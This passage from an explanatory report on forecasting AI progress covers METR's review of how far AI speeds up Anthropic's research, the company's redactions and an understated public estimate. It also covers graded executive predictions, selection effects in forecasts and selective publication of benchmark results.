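where t is the share of Claude-led work that the rater recognizes and f is the share of other work that it wrongly credits to Claude. Suppose Claude leads 12% of the work, and the rater recognizes 90% of that but also credits Claude with 17% of the rest. The index would then be 26%, more than twice the true figure.

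The low February figure limits how much of the rise rater error can explain. A rater that wrongly credited Claude with 17% of other work in February would have produced a figure of at least 17% for that month, so an error of this size could explain the rise only if it appeared later. That is possible, because people and Claude may now share more of the work, which makes it harder to classify. But some of the increase is probably real.

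A forecaster who took "leads" to mean that 26% of research no longer needs people would badly overestimate how much Anthropic has automated. Anthropic's researchers told METR that their work advances mainly with AI's help, not through fully autonomous contributions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

Staff opinions are even harder to use. In informal polls on the workplace messaging service Slack, Anthropic's employees said its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October 2026. That was double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because employees answered with little thought, and because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Someone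 who can prepare an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the computers to run it.

The wording of such questions matters too. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, rather than how much faster they worked. It gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard for her data. If this takes her one hour instead of the 20 it would have taken without AI, she has worked 20 times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth only two hours of her time, she would never have built it by hand, and her real gain is one hour.

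### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's review of Anthropic is the most detailed outside check of such claims so far. It found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The review occupied the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, but they did not try the unreleased models themselves.

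The benchmark part of the estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions about how difficulty varies between tasks, most of which fitted the data about equally well, gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

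The estimated speedup depends as much on the comparison period as on the recent data. When METR included models from all developers, the speedup fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The result also depends heavily on the starting date. Anthropic's own calculations from the spring gave a speedup of 1.9 if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.3 if it began with Opus 4.6, released less than three months later.

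METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the increase in speed. If the pace has doubled and other causes account for the remaining 20% of the increase, Anthropic would be improving its models at 1.2 times the old pace without AI. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of 2 / 1.2, or about 1.7. A forecaster who credits AI with the entire doubling would overstate its contribution, even if METR is right about the pace.

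Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind these estimates. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a statement that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's main conclusions about risk. Under their agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR lists the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions are hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

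Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement included in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. Naam considers the secrecy irresponsible and points out that OpenAI and Google have published data on how often their agents succeed.

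Both of Anthropic's reasons are plausible, and they would justify the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell which mattered more. METR reached its conclusions after seeing the hidden evidence, so the redactions don't show that this evidence would weaken them. But METR says much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to read it. Another team might have chosen a different number based on the same material.

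### A public figure that was too low

The clearest example of a misleading company statement in METR's work understated the importance of AI. Anthropic wrote in its public risk report of August 2026 that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, whose central estimate Brinsa describes as just under two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in that version. Anthropic added there that the true figure could plausibly be above two.

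"Not yet by a factor of 2" is literally consistent with an estimated speedup of 1.97. But if that estimate were about as uncertain as METR's benchmark result, there would be a 46% chance that the true speedup was more than two. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better, and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

The difference matters because Anthropic has promised to watch for certain levels of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic therefore had a reason to prefer a lower figure, though nothing METR published shows that Anthropic chose the wording for that reason. According to the private report,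 its own estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, which would also explain why the company was reluctant to say "two".

### Executives' predictions

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months" and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within 12 months. The first deadline passed in September 2025. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), a website that scores well-known predictions, marks the forecast as missed.

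Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant, but this makes little difference to the verdict on his 90% forecast. Eight months after the deadline, Anthropic reported "more than 80%" for its own code, and most companies probably use AI less than Anthropic does. Still, Claude wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's code before February 2025, so someone who assumed no change would have been much further from the May 2026 result than someone who took Amodei's 90% and allowed an extra eight months.

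AI Forecast Ledger also marks two other executives' forecasts for 2025 as missed. Elon Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". He didn't define "smarter", but at the end of 2025 AI systems were still worse than ordinary office workers at many computer tasks. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. His forecast is harder to grade because programmers did use agents in 2025 and "may" gives no probability to score.

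The website has settled five of its 11 forecasts and counts one as a success. One success in five is compatible with an underlying success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%. The site also picks the "loudest" predictions, which are likely to be more extreme than most.

The only successful forecast it lists is that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, which it credits to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about AI. The forecast comes from a bet, which shows only that Yudkowsky thought a medal more likely than his opponent did. He put the probability at 16% or more, so counting this as a successful forecast may give him too much credit.

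The grading rule also matters a lot for a 2016 forecast by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. He said people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would do better than them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss because the number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. The increase is strong evidence against his career advice, but it doesn't show whether AI could read scans better than radiologists, because a hospital may need more radiologists even when software does part of their work well.

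Todd thinks AI company leaders were only slightly too optimistic over the last 18 months. He suggests that someone who took their "six months" to mean six to 18 months would have done fairly well. Tripling the longer deadline in Amodei's forecast about code would move it to September 2026. Even that may be too early for the industry as a whole, given Google's figure of 75%.

An error of 12 months is not small if time horizons grow eightfold in that time. Todd's rule is also hard to apply to longer forecasts. "Five years" could mean 15 if executives' timelines should be tripled, or six if they are up to a year too short. Evidence from predictions over an 18-month period is not enough to tell which version is right, because most forecasts of AGI are for longer periods than that.

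### Selection and exaggeration

People who spoke publicly about AI tended to give early dates for human-level machines long before AI companies had large revenues. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) estimates that voluntary public statements give median dates less than a decade earlier than surveys do. It attributes a larger difference, about two decades, to choosing people from a group that is especially optimistic about AI.

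The larger effect can occur even if everyone is honest. Suppose people's honest estimates of the time until human-level AI are normally distributed, with a mean of 50 years and a standard deviation of 20 years. If only the most optimistic third find the subject promising enough to work on, the average estimate within the field will be about 28 years, 22 years shorter than that of the population as a whole.

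The smaller gap doesn't measure exaggeration either, because it could arise even if everyone gave the same dates in public as in an anonymous survey. A researcher who expects AI in ten years has more reason to write an article about it than one who expects it in 80, and a journalist has more reason to quote her. To detect exaggeration, someone would have to compare what the same people say in public and in private, as METR did with the two versions of Anthropic's report.

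Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions for a 2012 paper and concluded that experts' predicted dates looked much like those of non-experts and of people whose predictions had already failed. AI Impacts warns that errors in the analysis cast doubt on the similarity between experts and non-experts. Even if the two groups' dates did match, that would be weak evidence that expertise adds little, since non-experts may repeat what experts tell them.

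AI Impacts also considers two popular explanations for early dates. One is that people predict important technology will arrive shortly before their own likely death. AI Impacts thinks this has little effect on AI forecasts. The other is that people always expect AI in 20 to 30 years. AI Impacts finds weak evidence that forecasts cluster around 20 years, but little evidence that bias causes the cluster.

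This evidence shows how groups differ, but a more optimistic group may still be closer to the truth. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about AI benchmarks and made smaller errors. Adding 20 years to every expert's date to correct for selection into the field would therefore be a mistake unless people outside the field had better judgment.

### Choosing what to publish

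A company can also mislead people by publishing accurate results selectively. Suppose it tests a new model on 20 benchmarks. The model is only as good as the old one, but chance gives each measured gain a standard deviation of 2 points. If the company publishes only the five largest gains, they will average about 2.4 points.

Omitting unreleased models can also hide progress. Anthropic's published estimate of how much faster its models were improving was 1.7, while METR's was 1.9 because METR included models that Anthropic had not released. Forecasters who use only public models can miss months of progress inside the laboratories.

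Financial ties can extend to the tests used to measure AI capabilities. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see most of its solutions. The public learned of the funding only in December 2024, when OpenAI announced a high score for its o3 model. Epoch AI later measured a lower score for o3. Different test settings could explain the difference, so the lower score doesn't show that OpenAI misused its access. But people who read about the first score should have been told who paid for the test.

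Forecasters can go wrong by relying too heavily on guesses about companies' incentives. In the AI Digest survey, many respondents expected companies to hide high scores on the security benchmark Cybench, and the median forecast proved too low. Epoch AI thinks respondents may also have overestimated OpenAI's reluctance to raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks.

Companies have incentives both to publish and to hide a high security score. A high score can attract criticism, but it can also impress customers who want to find weaknesses in their own software. A company that hides its score risks embarrassment if an outside tester publishes one.

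Some of the same respondents made the opposite mistake on SWE-bench Verified, expecting fast progress partly because companies work hard to improve their scores on it. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic often puts this benchmark first when it announces a model. Yet the median forecast was too high, so respondents may have erred in both directions by guessing at companies' motives. Epoch AI had written explanations from only a few dozen respondents, so other reasons may have mattered more.

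### Outside checks and their limits

Outside evaluators can correct errors that readers would never notice. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative answer. METR also thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much about the risk. After Anthropic agreed to make changes, METR (2026) no longer objected to how the company presented its evidence, though it still recommended a better survey.

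How much an outside review is worth depends partly on what the evaluator may publish. METR examined AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). The companies decided which private evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR stated that nothing important to its conclusions had been withheld, apart from exceptions marked in the text. In its review of Anthropic's research in the autumn, METR warned of the opposite. With such statements, readers at least know when they have to take an evaluator's word for something.

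Disclosing funding helps too, but an evaluator can also depend on a company for access. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. An evaluator that needs such access has a reason not to offend the company that grants it. METR publicly criticized Anthropic's report anyway, which is better evidence of independence than a statement about funding.

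Fixed definitions would make companies' figures easier to compare over time. At present, a company can change or abandon a measure whenever it likes. For example, the median respondent to the AI Digest survey gave a 40% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of how well its models can persuade people, but nobody could score the forecast because OpenAI removed persuasion from its rating framework in April 2025. However, a fixed definition can become less useful as work changes. A count of AI-written code is less informative once AI writes nearly all code and people spend their time deciding what to build.

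Anthropic has also promised to let evaluators work inside the company, which McCandlish says is separate from METR's review. A second team with access to the same evidence could show whether METR's reading was unusual, even if Anthropic never published the evidence. Anthropic would have to let both teams report their estimates and say where they disagree.
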